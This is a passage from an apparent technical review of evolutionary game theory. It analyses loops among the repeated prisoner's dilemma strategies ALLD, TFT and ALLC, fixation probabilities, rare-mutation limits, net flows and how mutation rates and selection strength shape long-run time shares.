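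These add up to 2βN(m − 1). With a single round the sum is zero, since TFT then plays exactly like ALLC. With more rounds it is always positive. The cost cancels out because it strengthens the link from TFT to ALLC by as much as it weakens the link from ALLD to TFT. For a loop to form, the cost must be above zero, so that ALLC has an advantage over TFT, but small enough for TFT to replace ALLD. The table gives this upper limit.

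| Rounds | Reverse rule, N = 10 | Reverse rule, large N | Chance rule, large N and weak selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.44 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 6.7 | 8 | 5 |
| 20 | 15.6 | 18 | 11.7 |

For example, with ten rounds, N = 10 and a cost of 7, the exponents are −3β, 63β and 120β. They still add up to 180β, but the first arrow now points to ALLD, so there is no loop.

With ten rounds and a cost of 2, the reverse rule gives a loop in every population of four or more, whereas the chance rule at β = 0.01 gives one only from N = 5 to about N = 570. In larger populations, TFT's chance of replacing ALLD is below 1/N. At N = 1,000 it is roughly one in 2,300, but ALLD's chance of replacing TFT is so small that the reverse rule still gives a very strong arrow to TFT.

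This happens because TFT players are at a disadvantage while they are rare. In a large population, the running total of their payoff advantage falls to about −N(1 + q)²/[4(m − 1)] before rising, and TFT's chance of fixation shrinks exponentially with β times the size of this dip. More rounds make the dip shallower, while a higher cost or a larger population makes it deeper. Going from 10 rounds to 19 doubles m − 1, so a population twice as large has the same dip.

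Fudenberg and Imhof (2008), in *Monotone Imitation Dynamics in Large Populations*, prove related results for a wide class of processes, including the Moran process and several forms of imitation. They assume that TFT has no cost. With a finite number of rounds, ALLD is a strict Nash equilibrium, and the chance that any other strategy takes over from it shrinks exponentially with population size. With infinitely many rounds and average payoffs, TFT's first-round loss no longer counts, and its chance of taking over from ALLD shrinks no faster than 1/√N. They also show that, over a range of moderate population sizes, a game with enough rounds behaves like the infinite one. The strength of the loop's weakest link, from ALLD to TFT, therefore depends on how many rounds people play relative to the population size.

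### Neutral links

Without the cost, TFT and ALLC are neutral, and drift (change by chance alone) replaces the arrow between them. If nobody makes mistakes, any two strategies that never defect first are also neutral, because everyone cooperates in every round when only those two are present. Fudenberg and Imhof's example includes a third such strategy, neutral with both TFT and ALLC, which repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one.

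Neutral pairs are common. Chen and Fu classified the pairs among 110 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and found that 24% were neutral, 43% were dominance pairs, 23% were bistable and 9% coexisted.

Neither rule gives an arrow to a neutral pair, so the loop of ALLD, TFT and ALLC is strictly open when TFT has no cost. The population can still go round it. In the example with N = 10 and β = 0.01, ALLC takes over TFT with probability 0.1, and a defector then takes over ALLC with probability 0.17. The cost does not affect the sum of the exponents, so the product of the three forward fixation probabilities is still about six times the product of the three backward ones, and the population still has a preferred direction around the loop.

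Chen and Fu draw a neutral pair as a link that runs both ways. This keeps the route through drift in the network, but it can also produce meaningless loops. For example, three strategies that are all neutral with one another would form a loop in each direction, yet a population would wander among them at random. A loop that includes neutral links is therefore evidence of cycling in a particular direction only if its gap sum is positive.

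### Loops of more than three strategies

The exponents cancel in the same way for any number of strategies, so a longer loop also needs a positive gap sum and a positive exponent on every link. Chen and Fu give an example with six strategies. They sort strategies into those that never, sometimes or always exploit an unconditional cooperator. The six-strategy loop and a three-strategy loop they also show both pass through all three classes.

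Under the reverse rule, a loop of more than three strategies can occur without a loop of three only if there are ties. If every pair of strategies has exactly one arrow, the network is called a tournament, and Chatterjee and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments*, note that every loop in a tournament contains a loop of three. Suppose a loop runs from A to B to C and on through other strategies back to A. If the arrow between A and C leads from C to A, then A, B and C form a loop. If it leads from A to C, the loop can skip B and become one strategy shorter. Repeating this eventually leaves a loop of three. Checking every triple is therefore enough to tell whether a network without ties has a loop.

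This shortcut fails under the chance rule, because some pairs have no arrow. Here is a game with four strategies:

| | against A | against B | against C | against D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

B dominates A, C dominates B, D dominates C and A dominates D, which makes a loop of four. In the other two pairs, A with C and B with D, each strategy earns 2 against itself and 0 against the other. In any population of more than two, a single mutant in these pairs takes over with probability below 1/N, so there is no arrow between them under the chance rule and no loop of three. The takeover probability is the same in both directions, however. Treating that tie as a two-way arrow creates loops of three, each of which depends on a takeover that selection hinders.

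In a network of many strategies, finding the strongly connected parts is easier than listing every loop. A strongly connected part is a set of strategies in which a path of arrows leads from each strategy to every other. The part that contains strategy X consists of X and every other strategy that can be reached from X both by following the arrows forwards and by following them backwards. If there are no such other strategies, X is not on any loop.

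Under the chance rule, a part can consist of just two coexisting strategies with an arrow each way, which is not a loop. Under the reverse rule without ties, a part with more than one strategy has at least three. The parts then also have a fixed order, with all arrows between any two parts pointing the same way, because arrows in both directions would merge them into one.

### How common loops are

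If a coin flip decided the direction of each arrow, three strategies would have eight equally likely patterns of arrows. Two of these are loops, so a quarter of all triples would form a loop. Arrows that come from payoffs form loops less often, because each strategy's payoff against itself affects two of the arrows.

Suppose all nine payoffs are independent draws from the same normal distribution and the population is large. The exponent of the link from X to Y then has the sign of

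u(Y, X) − u(X, Y) + u(Y, Y) − u(X, X),

which has four independent terms and a variance of 4, if each payoff has a variance of 1. The link from Y to Z contains u(Y, Y) with the opposite sign. This is the only term that the two links share, so their covariance is −1 and their correlation is −1/4. For three normal variables with mean zero and the same correlation r between each pair, the probability that all are positive is

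1/8 + 3 arcsin(r)/(4π).

With r = −1/4, this gives a probability of 0.065 for a loop in one direction. The loop can run in either direction, so the total probability of a loop is about 0.13. If r were −1/2, the three exponents would always add up to zero, and the formula correctly gives a probability of zero.

The share of games with a loop depends on the weight given to payoffs between players with the same strategy. In a population of two, such players never meet, and the share is the full 25%. It is 16% for N = 10 and approaches 13% as the population grows. For Jeong and colleagues' ring, where these payoffs count three times as much, the same calculation under weak selection gives only 2.7% in a large population.

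Here, a strategy's payoff against itself acts like general quality, helping or harming it against every rival. *The Network HHD* (2020) finds the same effect in contests whose outcomes depend on the competitors' traits. When average performance varies widely between competitors, some do well or badly against almost everyone, and loops become less common.

Many of these loops include a pair in which neither strategy dominates. Park, Pichugin and Traulsen (2020), in *Why is cyclic dominance so rare?*, count only triples in which one strategy dominates the other in every pair, and find that 1 in 13 of these, or 7.7%, form a loop when payoffs are random. This fraction follows from comparing the payoffs in each column of the payoff matrix. In a loop, each strategy's payoff against itself must lie between the payoffs the other two earn against it, in a set order. The probability of this is 1/6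 for each strategy, and a loop can run in two directions, so the chance of a loop is 2 × (1/6)³, or 1/108. In a ranking, the top strategy must earn more against itself than the other two earn against it, and the bottom strategy must earn less. Each of these has a probability of 1/3, while the middle strategy's condition still has a probability of 1/6. There are six possible rankings, so the chance of a ranking is 6 × 1/54, or 12/108.

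Fewer than 1% of random three-strategy games therefore have a loop made entirely of dominance pairs, while 13% have a loop under the reverse rule. So most loops of arrows include at least one bistable or coexisting pair, as the loop of ALLD, TFT and ALLC does.

Strategies that arise by mutation are also less likely to form loops than strategies with unrelated payoffs. Park and colleagues simulated populations in which a new type inherits its parent's payoffs with some random changes. Among triples in which one strategy dominated the other in every pair, only about 3.3% were loops. A parent and its offspring tend to beat and lose to the same rivals, whereas in a loop the third strategy has to beat one of them and lose to the other. The simulations used a different model of competition, with births, deaths and a changing population size, but this reasoning does not depend on those details.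 It suggests that loops are more likely among strategies from different sources than among close relatives.

Any given triple is unlikely to form a loop, but a large random set of strategies has enough triples that it will usually contain some loops. Ten strategies contain 120 triples, so with random payoffs and a large population one would expect about 15 or 16 loops of three, compared with 30 if coin flips decided the arrows. A tournament of ten can contain at most 40, according to a classical formula that Chatterjee and Bhattacharya quote.

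Most research on random games has studied a different kind of loop, in which each strategy has a single arrow to its best reply, the strategy that earns the most against it. Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, consider two players who take turns switching to the best reply to each other's current strategy. In a symmetric game with n strategies and random payoffs, the expected number of separate cycles, including equilibria where neither player would switch, grows as ¾ ln n. Multiplying the number of strategies by ten therefore adds fewer than two cycles on average, while the length of the longest cycle grows in proportion to √n.

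In large games, the number of best-reply loops with exactly three strategies follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1/3, so the chance of at least one is about 28%. *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (2017) found that these loops predict whether several learning rules, including the replicator equation, converge in random games.

Best-reply loops and loops of fixation arrows can differ, so a count of one cannot be used as a count of the other. In the ten-round game, the best reply to TFT is ALLC, the best reply to ALLC is ALLD, and the best reply to ALLD is ALLD. Players who always switch to the best reply therefore stay at ALLD, but a finite population that changes through rare newcomers can move from ALLD to TFT.

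## Mathematical analysis: what a population does on a loop when mutations are rare

The arrows show which way each takeover tends to go, but not how long a population keeps each strategy or how often it completes the loop. Fudenberg and Imhof (2006) proved a theorem in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations* that lets us calculate both from fixation probabilities and mutation rates.

### The rare-mutation theorem

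The theorem concerns a population of fixed size. Its composition is the number of individuals using each strategy, and ε stands for the overall mutation rate. With mutation, the population can get from any composition to any other. There are four further assumptions:

- Without mutation, a strategy that has disappeared never returns.
- Without mutation, every mixed population eventually becomes homogeneous.
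- When ε is small, a single Y player appears in a homogeneous population of X with probability of about ε × μ_XY per step. The chance that two or more mutants appear at once is negligible by comparison.
- The possible takeovers lead to only one long-run pattern, wherever the population starts.

The last assumption holds whenever every kind of mutant has some chance of appearing and of taking over. It fails if there are two different homogeneous populations that a single mutant can never take over.

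Write ρ_XY for the chance that a single Y player takes over a population of X. The takeover rate from X to Y is then

r_XY = μ_XY × ρ_XY.

According to the theorem, as ε shrinks to zero, so does the fraction of time the population is mixed. The time share of each strategy approaches its share in a simpler process, which has one state for each homogeneous population and jumps from X to Y at rate r_XY. This process takes far less work to analyze. With ten strategies it has only ten states, while a population of 100 has more than four trillion possible compositions.

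Halving the mutation rate ε doubles the average wait for the next mutant but hardly changes how long a mutant takes to take over or die out. When ε is small enough, almost every mutant takes over or dies out long before the next one appears, so the population can be treated as jumping from one strategy to another.

### How the proof works

The proof uses only the moments when the population is homogeneous. The population's states at those moments form a random process with one state per strategy. As ε approaches zero, the share of time this process spends in each state approaches the share in the full process, because the population spends a vanishing fraction of its time in mixed compositions. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) gives a short argument for this with two strategies. As ε shrinks, the expected time in mixed compositions between two visits to a homogeneous state stays below a fixed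 limit, while the wait for a mutation grows without limit.

Consider the chance that a population of X has become a population of Y when it is next homogeneous. For this to happen, a Y player has to appear and then take over. Divided by ε, this chance approaches r_XY as ε approaches 0. Another mutation could interrupt the takeover, but this matters less as ε falls. Fudenberg and Imhof show that the chance of a contest remaining undecided after t steps shrinks at least geometrically with t, so contests long enough for an interruption contribute almost nothing.

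Finally, the time shares must be such that the population leaves each strategy as often as it arrives at it. Since ε multiplies every rate, it cancels from these equations. It affects how fast the population moves between strategies but not the share of time it spends at each.

For small ε, the population spends a fraction of time proportional to ε in mixtures of two strategies, and a still smaller fraction in mixtures of three or more. The dynamics with all the strategies present therefore have no effect on the limit. In the textbook rock-paper-scissors game, an infinite population spirals inwards or outwards depending on the size of a loss, but in the rare-mutation limit a finite population spends one third of its time at each strategy in both cases. How rare mutations must be for the limit to apply depends on the population size and on whether any two strategies coexist.

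McAvoy (2015), in *Comment on "Imitation processes with small mutations"*, gave another proof that requires only that, with rare mutations, the process has a single stationary distribution, meaning one set of long-run shares of time spent in each population composition. The population no longer has to be able to get from any composition to any other, so the result also covers, for example, a process in which one strategy can die out and no mutation can bring it back.

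*Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (2015) extends the theorem to games with different roles, such as the sender and the receiver of a signal, with a separate population for each role. A mutant's payoff depends only on the other populations, which stay homogeneous until the mutant's strategy has either taken over its own population or died out, because mutations are rare. The mutant's advantage is therefore constant, which makes the fixation probability much easier to calculate.

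### From takeover rates to time shares

With three strategies, numbered 1 to 3, the time shares are proportional to these three weights:

w₁ = r₂₁r₃₁ + r₂₁r₃₂ + r₃₁r₂₃

w₂ = r₁₂r₃₂ + r₁₂r₃₁ + r₃₂r₁₃

w₃ = r₁₃r₂₃ + r₁₃r₂₁ + r₂₃r₁₂

Each product corresponds to one way for the other two strategies to lead to a given strategy. In w₁, 2 and 3 both lead directly to 1, or 3 leads to 1 through 2, or 2 leads to 1 through 3.

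The same rule works for any number of strategies. Zia and Schmittmann, in *Probability currents as principal characteristics in the statistical mechanics*, explain it using trees, which are sets of links that connect all the states without forming a loop. Three states have 3 trees, four have 16 and ten have 100 million, so with more than a few strategies it is easier to solve the balance equations directly.

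The formula simplifies when takeovers against the arrows are so rare that the loop is effectively one-way. If the loop runs from 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1, the population must pass along every link equally often, so

(share of 1) × r₁₂ = (share of 2) × r₂₃ = (share of 3) × r₃₁.

The share of time the population spends with each strategy is then inversely proportional to the rate at which the next strategy replaces it. It spends the most time with the strategy that is replaced most slowly.

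Wang and Durrett (2018), in *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games*, give an example with these payoffs:

| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Strategy 2 | −3 | 0 | 2 |
| Strategy 3 | 4 | −1 | 0 |

Strategy 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1. Wang and Durrett study large populations in which β is small but β × N is large. A newcomer with the winning strategy then takes over with a probability proportional to its advantage when it first appears. That advantage is 4 for strategy 3 among players of 1, 1 for strategy 1 among players of 2, and 2 for strategy 2 among players of 3. The time the population spends at each strategy is inversely proportional to the advantage of the strategy that replaces it, so the time shares of strategies 1, 2 and 3 are in the ratio 1/4 : 1 : 1/2, which gives 1/7, 4/7 and 2/7.

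Strategies can also have equal time shares when their payoffs differ. *Stability and robustness analysis of cooperation cycles driven by destructive agents* (Requejo, Camacho and colleagues, 2012) studies a loop of cooperators, defectors and "jokers", who damage a common project without benefiting from it. Under one of its imitation rules, individuals always copy a better-paid strategy and never a worse one. A strategy with a payoff advantage is then certain to take over, however small the advantage, so each strategy has a time share of one third, whatever damage the jokers cause, as long as the loop exists.

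### The worked example

The loop of ALLD, TFT and ALLC is not one-way in a population of ten with β = 0.01, because takeovers against the arrows are common. The formula needs all six fixation probabilities. Assuming that every mutation is equally likely, they are:

| Resident | Replaced by the next strategy in the loop | Replaced by the previous one | Time share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD | 0.108 (TFT) | 0.051 (ALLC) | 41% |
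| TFT | 0.109 (ALLC) | 0.071 (ALLD) | 36% |
| ALLC | 0.170 (ALLD) | 0.091 (TFT) | 23% |

The population reaches each of the three strategies almost equally often but stays with them for different lengths of time. On average, a population of defectors lasts until about 12.6 mutants have appeared, a TFT population until 11.1 have, and an ALLC population until 7.7 have. ALLC has the smallest share of the time because both other strategies can replace it fairly easily.

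The one-way formula would give 38% ALLD, 38% TFT and 24% ALLC, which is close but does not show the gap between ALLD and TFT. It is much more accurate under stronger selection. At β = 0.1, it gives 56%, 34% and 10%, and the full formula gives 56%, 35% and 9%.

### Net flow as the measure of cycling

The share of time a population spends at each strategy can't alone show whether it cycles, because a population that wandered at random among the three strategies could have the same shares. A cycling population goes round the loop in one direction more often than the other.

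Net flow measures this. The net flow from X to Y is

(share of X) × r_XY − (share of Y) × r_YX.

Here it is convenient to measure time in units in which one newcomer of each of the two absent strategies arrives on average, or two newcomers per unit. The worked example then has these flows:

| Link | Forward | Backward | Total traffic | Net flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD to TFT | 0.044 | 0.026 | 0.070 | 0.018 |
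| TFT to ALLC | 0.039 | 0.021 | 0.061 | 0.018 |
| ALLC to ALLD | 0.039 | 0.021 | 0.060 | 0.018 |

The net flow is the same on every link because the population must leave each strategy as often as it arrives. This flow is between 26% and 31% of the total traffic on each link. About 64 of every 100 takeovers go forward round the loop and 36 go back. The population completes one net forward lap for about every 109 newcomers, of which about ten take over. If a newcomer arrives every 1,000 updates, a net lap takes about 109,000 updates.

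At β = 0.1, the total traffic is only slightly higher, at 0.070 to 0.076, but the net flow is 0.070, so almost every takeover now goes forward. Stronger selection makes this population cycle more regularly but barely increases how often it changes strategy.

The net flow can also be calculated directly from the takeover rates:

net flow = (r₁₂r₂₃r₃₁ − r₁₃r₃₂r₂₁) / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃).

The numerator is the product of the forward rates minus the product of the backward rates. When the two products are equal (Kolmogorov's criterion), there is no net flow on any link. If all mutations are equally likely, the products are equal exactly when the gap sum from the previous section is zero, because the logarithm of their ratio is βN/2 times that sum. Under very weak selection, the net flow is approximately β × (gap sum)/18. In the worked example, where the gap sum is 36, this approximation gives 0.020,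 and the exact value is 0.018.

In a potential game, the gap sum is zero for every three strategies, so the population never cycles in the rare-mutation limit. It still changes strategy, possibly often. The share of time it spends at each strategy depends only on the strategies' values, as defined in the previous section. If one strategy's value is higher than another's by v, its share is exp(v) times as large.

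A loop of arrows guarantees a net flow, but a net flow can also occur without a loop. Raising the cost of TFT from 2 to 7 reverses the arrow between ALLD and TFT, which breaks the loop, and leaves the gap sum at 36. The population then spends 48% of its time at ALLD, 27% at TFT and 25% at ALLC, and the net flow is still 0.018. A single defector now takes over a TFT population with probability 0.090, slightly more than the 0.087 for a single TFT player among defectors. But the population consists of defectors much more often than of TFT players, so TFT has more opportunities to replace ALLD. A net flow by itself therefore shows only that the gap sum is not zero.

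*Landscape and flux for quantifying global stability and dynamics of game theory* (Xu and Wang, 2018) uses a similar measure for a population that contains ALLD, TFT and ALLC at the same time. The flow there runs between neighbouring mixtures of the three strategies rather than between homogeneous populations, and it is zero if every movement is as frequent as its reverse.

### Grouping strategies into classes

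With dozens of strategies, a table of individual flows is too large to interpret, so researchers sort strategies into classes, such as the three that Chen and Fu use. The net flow between two classes is the sum of the net flows over all pairs with one strategy in each class.

The balance rule also applies to classes, because the total net flow into every strategy is zero, so the total into any class is zero too. With two classes, there is therefore no net flow between them. With three classes, the net flow from class 1 to class 2 must equal the net flow from class 2 to class 3 and the net flow from class 3 to class 1. Unless these flows are zero, they form a cycle.

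A rock-paper-scissors pattern among three classes is very easy to find. In a game with many strategies and arbitrary payoffs, the flows between classes would balance exactly only by coincidence, so almost any way of sorting the strategies into three classes gives a circular flow, even splitting an alphabetical list into thirds. A circular flow is therefore very weak evidence that the classes behave like rock, paper and scissors, and equal flows on the three links are no additional evidence.

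A claim that classes cycle should include the size of the net flow, preferably as a fraction of the total traffic between the classes. A net flow of 0.018 is 30% of the traffic when the total is 0.06, but only 0.3% when the total is 6. It is also useful to compare the flow with the flows that result from sorting the same strategies into three classes at random. If the proposed classes have a flow no larger than random ones typically do, the cycle comes from the arithmetic of sorting strategies into three classes, and the proposed classification adds nothing to the explanation.

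Grouping strategies into classes can also hide a cycle. The four-strategy game in the previous section has a loop from A to B to C to D and back to A. If A and C form one class, and B and D are each their own class, the flow from the first class into B equals the flow from B back into it, and the same is true for D. The net flows between classes are then all zero, although the population still goes round the loop. If C and D form a class instead, with A and B on their own, the full flow appears between the classes.

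With more classes, the flows no longer have to be equal, so the results are more informative. *Markov generators as non-hermitian supersymmetric quantum Hamiltonians* (2024) describes how to break down the net flows of any such process into one flow for each independent loop. If every pair of n classes is linked, there are (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 independent loops, which is one for three classes, three for four and six for five.

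The flow between classes depends on how much time the population spends at each strategy, so averaging fixation probabilities equally over all members of a class can give the wrong answer. A few strategies may also account for most of the flow. If each class has thirty members but nearly all the flow passes between three strategies, one from each class, the evidence for a cycle applies only to those three.

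### When some mutations are likelier than others

The theorem depends on mutation rates and fixation probabilities only through their product, μ_XY × ρ_XY. A transition between two strategies is therefore equally slow whether mutants rarely appear or rarely take over the population. Making every mutation rarer by the same factor doesn't change the share of time the population spends at each strategy, but changing the ratios between mutation rates does, however rare mutations are overall.

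Fudenberg and Imhof illustrate this with a game in which each of three strategies is the best reply to itself. With equal mutation rates, a population of ten spends 71.6%, 6.1% and 22.3% of its time at the three strategies. If players of the second strategy mutate 100 times less often than the others, the shares become 10.1%, 86.7% and 3.2%, so the least common strategy becomes the most common.

This is because every product in w₁ and w₃ contains one rate for leaving strategy 2, and no product in w₂ does. Dividing both of those rates by 100 therefore makes strategy 2's weight 100 times larger relative to the others. Selection can still outweigh this effect. In a population of 50, strategy 2's share of time rises from almost zero to only 0.4%, while strategy 3 keeps more than 91% in both cases.

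Mutation rates also affect the net flow. The table shows several changes to the loop of ALLD, TFT and ALLC. N = 10 and β = 0.01 in every row but the last. A unit of time is now the average wait for a newcomer on a route whose mutation rate is unchanged.

| Change | ALLD | TFT | ALLC | Net flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 36% | 23% | 0.018 forward |
| ALLD players mutate a tenth as often | 87% | 8% | 5% | 0.004 forward |
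| No mutation between TFT and ALLC | 35% | 54% | 11% | 0 |
| No mutation from TFT to ALLC, but the reverse still occurs | 34% | 60% | 7% | 0.006 backward |
| No selection, and mutation from ALLC to ALLD is twice as likely | 42% | 33% | 25% | 0.008 forward |

Removing all mutation between TFT and ALLC stops the cycle, even though the payoffs and arrows stay the same. The remaining links form a row with ALLD in the middle. *Spectral signature of nonequilibrium conditions* (2011) notes that when three states form a row, moves between neighbours are equally frequent in both directions over the long run, whatever the rates. If only the mutation from TFT to ALLC is missing, the population cannot complete the loop forwards, so any complete laps go the other way.

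The last row has no selection, so every newcomer has the neutral chance of 0.1. The single unequal mutation rate produces the net flow and time shares close to those of the original example. *Open Markov Processes and Reaction Networks* (2017) contains the same pattern in abstract form, with five equal rates and one different. *The coalescent in finite populations with arbitrary, fixed structure* (2022) proves more generally that, without selection, the mutation pattern alone determines how common each type is in the long run. A net flow is therefore evidence of a cycle in the game only if mutation could not have caused it, as when all mutations are equally likely.

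Researchers usually set the mutation rates in a model to be equal. *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2012) examines what depends on this choice. For two strategies, it shows that some ratio of mutation rates can always cancel a disadvantage in the game, as long as selection is not infinitely strong. In the worked example with TFT and ALLD, this happens if TFT players mutate into defectors 1.52 times as often as defectors mutate into TFT players. At β = 0.1, the ratio would have to be about 67.

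They then studied eight strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Three digits give each strategy's first move, its reply to cooperation and its reply to defection, where 0 means cooperate and 1 means defect. ALLC is 000, TFT is 001 and ALLD is 111. With equal mutation rates, TFT was the most common strategy over a wide range of selection strengths, and ALLD overtook it only when selection was very strong. When a mutation could change only one digit, ALLD overtook TFT at a much lower selection strength.

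Under the one-digit rule, TFT and ALLC are still one mutation apart, but ALLD is two mutations from TFT and three from ALLC. Two of the three transitions in the loop therefore cannot happen through a single mutation. The population can move from ALLD to TFT only through some other strategy, such as 101, which defects first and then copies the other player's last move.

The effect can also be to increase cooperation, as *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* reports for strategies that cooperate with some probability. When new strategies mostly had cooperation probabilities near 0 or 1, instead of evenly spread ones, cooperation rose slightly at an error rate of 1% and could rise much more at 0.01%.

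García and Traulsen found a similar dependence in a game where players could contribute to a common project, exploit it, contribute and punish exploiters, or stay out. With equal mutation rates, the population spent most of its time with contributors who punished. If players who stayed out mutated into the other types rarely enough, staying out became more common than taking part, unless the population was large. Under strong selection, only drift can replace the contributors who punish, and this takes longer in a larger population.

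The economists Bergin and Lipman showed earlier, in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (1996), that small mutation rates single out a particular long-run outcome only if one restricts how those rates vary with the state of the population. Which restriction is reasonable depends on whether mutation represents a genetic change, a copying error or a deliberate experiment, since these may favour different transitions between states.

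### When stronger selection changes the order

Selection strength can change which strategy is the most common, even when every arrow keeps its direction under the reverse rule. The loop of ALLD, TFT and ALLC provides an example. Take ten rounds per match, a cost of 1 for TFT and a population of 50:

| β | TFT takes over ALLD | ALLC takes over TFT | ALLD takes over ALLC | ALLD share | TFT share | ALLC share |
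|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.035 | 0.025 | 0.101 | 35% | 53% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 0.043 | 0.096 | 0.654 | 66% | 30% | 4% |

TFT is the most common strategy at β = 0.01, and ALLD is the most common at β = 0.1, because stronger selection makes TFT much easier to displace but not ALLD. ALLC always earns more than TFT when only those two are present, so its chance of taking over a TFT population nearly quadruples. Stronger selection barely helps TFT take over an ALLD population, because a lone TFT player starts at a disadvantage.

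The order can change because different things matter under weak and strong selection. When selection is very weak, traffic is nearly equal in both directions on every link, and a strategy's successes and failures against all rivals simply add up. With three strategies and equal mutation rates, each time share is approximately

1/3 + (sum of the exponents of the links leading to the strategy)/9.

For the original example, with N = 10 and β = 0.01, this gives 42%, 36% and 22%, close to the exact shares. Antal, Traulsen and colleagues (2008), in *Mutation–selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies*, derived the corresponding condition for any number of strategies in a large population. When selection is weak and mutation is rare, selection makes strategy X more common than average if

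u(X, X) + u(X, Y) − u(Y, X) − u(Y, Y),

added up over all rivals Y, is positive.

On a one-way loop, by contrast, a strategy's share relative to the others depends only on the rate at which the next strategy replaces it, not on its own victories. In Wang and Durrett's example, strategy 3 is the most common under weak selection because its large advantage over 1 outweighs its smaller disadvantage against 2. Once β × N exceeds about 2, strategy 2 overtakes it because 2 is the hardest to displace.

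Wu, García and colleagues (2013), in an earlier paper with the same title as Wang and Durrett's, examined how common such changes are. In two-player games with two strategies, the order never changes under the imitation processes they studied. With three strategies and random payoffs, it changed at least once in about a quarter of games as selection grew stronger. This proportion rose quickly with the number of strategies, until a change was almost certain.

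Checking only the weakest and strongest selection can miss changes in the order of the strategies. Wu and colleagues proved that in some three-strategy games all time shares are equal at β = 0 and again as β becomes very large, yet the order changes in between. The way payoffs are converted into reproductive success also matters at intermediate strengths. *Intriguing effects of selection intensity on the evolution of prosocial behaviors* points out that the usual conversions are all effectively equivalent under weak selection, but not beyond it. A claim that one strategy on a loop is the most common therefore holds only for the range of selection strengths, and the payoff conversion, for which it has been calculated.

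## Mathematical analysis: when several strategies are present at once

The time shares and net flows calculated in the rare-mutation limit are exact only as the mutation rate approaches zero. At any positive rate, a new mutant sometimes appears before an earlier contest has ended, so three strategies can be present at once. The arrows compare strategies in pairs, so they do not describe such a mixture.

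### How rare mutations have to be

*How small are small mutation rates?* (Wu, Gokhale and colleagues, 2011) compares the true long-run share of time that a two-strategy population spends in each state with the share predicted by the rare-mutation limit. The mutation rate μ is the probability that an update is a mutation instead of an imitation. The limit's error ranges from 0, when the two sets of shares agree exactly, to 1, when they have nothing in common.

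The error is small if μ is well below 1/(N ln N), except for pairs of strategies that coexist, where μ has to be below exp(−N)/√N. In a population of 100, these thresholds are about 0.002 and 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵.

To meet the first threshold, the average time between mutants, 1/μ updates, must be longer than a contest between a mutant and the residents, which lasts on the order of N ln N updates.

Both thresholds leave out constant factors, which can be large. According to the exact formula for the distribution of a neutral pair under this process, a population of 100 is homogeneous only 17% of the time at μ = 0.002, 90% at μ = 0.0001, and 99% at μ = 0.00001. Earlier researchers used the stricter condition that μN² be far below 1, which is a safer guide here. For N = 100, it requires μ far below 0.0001.

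### Why coexisting pairs take so long

Suppose that strategies A and B each earn 1 against their own kind and 2 against the other, so that selection pushes the population towards an equal mixture. For A to take over from that mixture, its numbers must rise from N/2 to N against selection. A's disadvantage grows from 0 to about 1 over these N/2 steps, averaging one half. Multiplying the odds of all the steps gives exp(−βN/4). With N = 100 and β = 1, that is about 1 in 70 billion, and the population fluctuates around the mixture until such an unlikely run of steps occurs.

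The formulas of Wu and colleagues give the average length of a contest that starts with a single mutant, including the many contests that end quickly. For N = 100:

| Pair | β | Average contest, in updates | μ at which the population is mixed 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | any | 1,040 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| A and B | 0.1 | 3,800 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| A and B | 1 | 4 × 10¹² | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The proof of the exp(−N)/√N threshold assumes β = 1 and payoffs of around 1, so the threshold is only a guide to how fast the requirement tightens as the population grows. With the earlier payoffs a, b, c and d, the exponent for a large population is βN(b − d)²/[2(b + c − a − d)], which is N/4 in the last row, not N. Wu and colleagues find that 1/(N ln N) is the right scale for coexisting pairs too if selection weakens as the population grows, so that βN stays about the same. The strict requirement applies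 when βN is large.

Long contests leave time for a third strategy to appear. At μ = 0.00001 and β = 1, about 40 million mutants arrive during an average contest between A and B. Suppose some of them use a strategy Z that earns 1.2 against everyone, including other Z players, while A and B earn 1.1 against Z. Z dominates A and B separately, so arrows lead from each of them to Z, and in the rare-mutation limit the population spends nearly all its time at Z. But in an equal mixture of A and B, A and B players earn 1.5 each and a Z player earns only 1.2, so the mixture keeps Z out.

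If Z earns 1.6 instead, it also has the advantage in the mixture and can replace A and B together, without the population ever becoming all A or all B. The arrows are the same in both cases because neither involves the mixture.

Coexisting pairs made up 9% of the pairs that Chen and Fu classified, which is common enough for this to matter. The theorem of Wu and colleagues also covers only two strategies. They conjecture that the 1/(N ln N) threshold still holds for more than two strategies if no group of them has a stable mixture.

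Some rare-mutation results may still hold at higher mutation rates. *Stochastic Evolutionary Dynamics of Trust Games with Asymmetric Parameters* (2020) labels each mixed population by its most frequent strategy and reports that the rare-mutation calculation can still predict how often each label occurs. Predicting the label is weaker than predicting the population's composition, and a mixture like that of A and B has no clear majority to label it by.

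### Rock, paper and scissors in a finite population

In rock-paper-scissors, no two strategies can coexist without the third, but a mixture of all three can be stable. When all three are present in a finite population, how the population changes depends on both selection and chance. On average, chance always pushes it towards losing a strategy.

The product xyz of the three shares, which falls as a population moves outwards, shows why. If one rock player switches to paper, x falls by 1/N, y rises by 1/N and the product changes by

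z(x − y)/N − z/N².

If a paper player switches to rock, the first term changes sign but the second does not. In the balanced game, where s = 1, the first terms cancel on average over the three pairs, leaving the second terms, which always lower the product. If each update has a total probability xy of switching a player between rock and paper, and likewise for the other pairs, the product falls by an average of 3xyz/N² per update. A finite population therefore drifts slowly outward from the closed orbit that an infinite population would follow.

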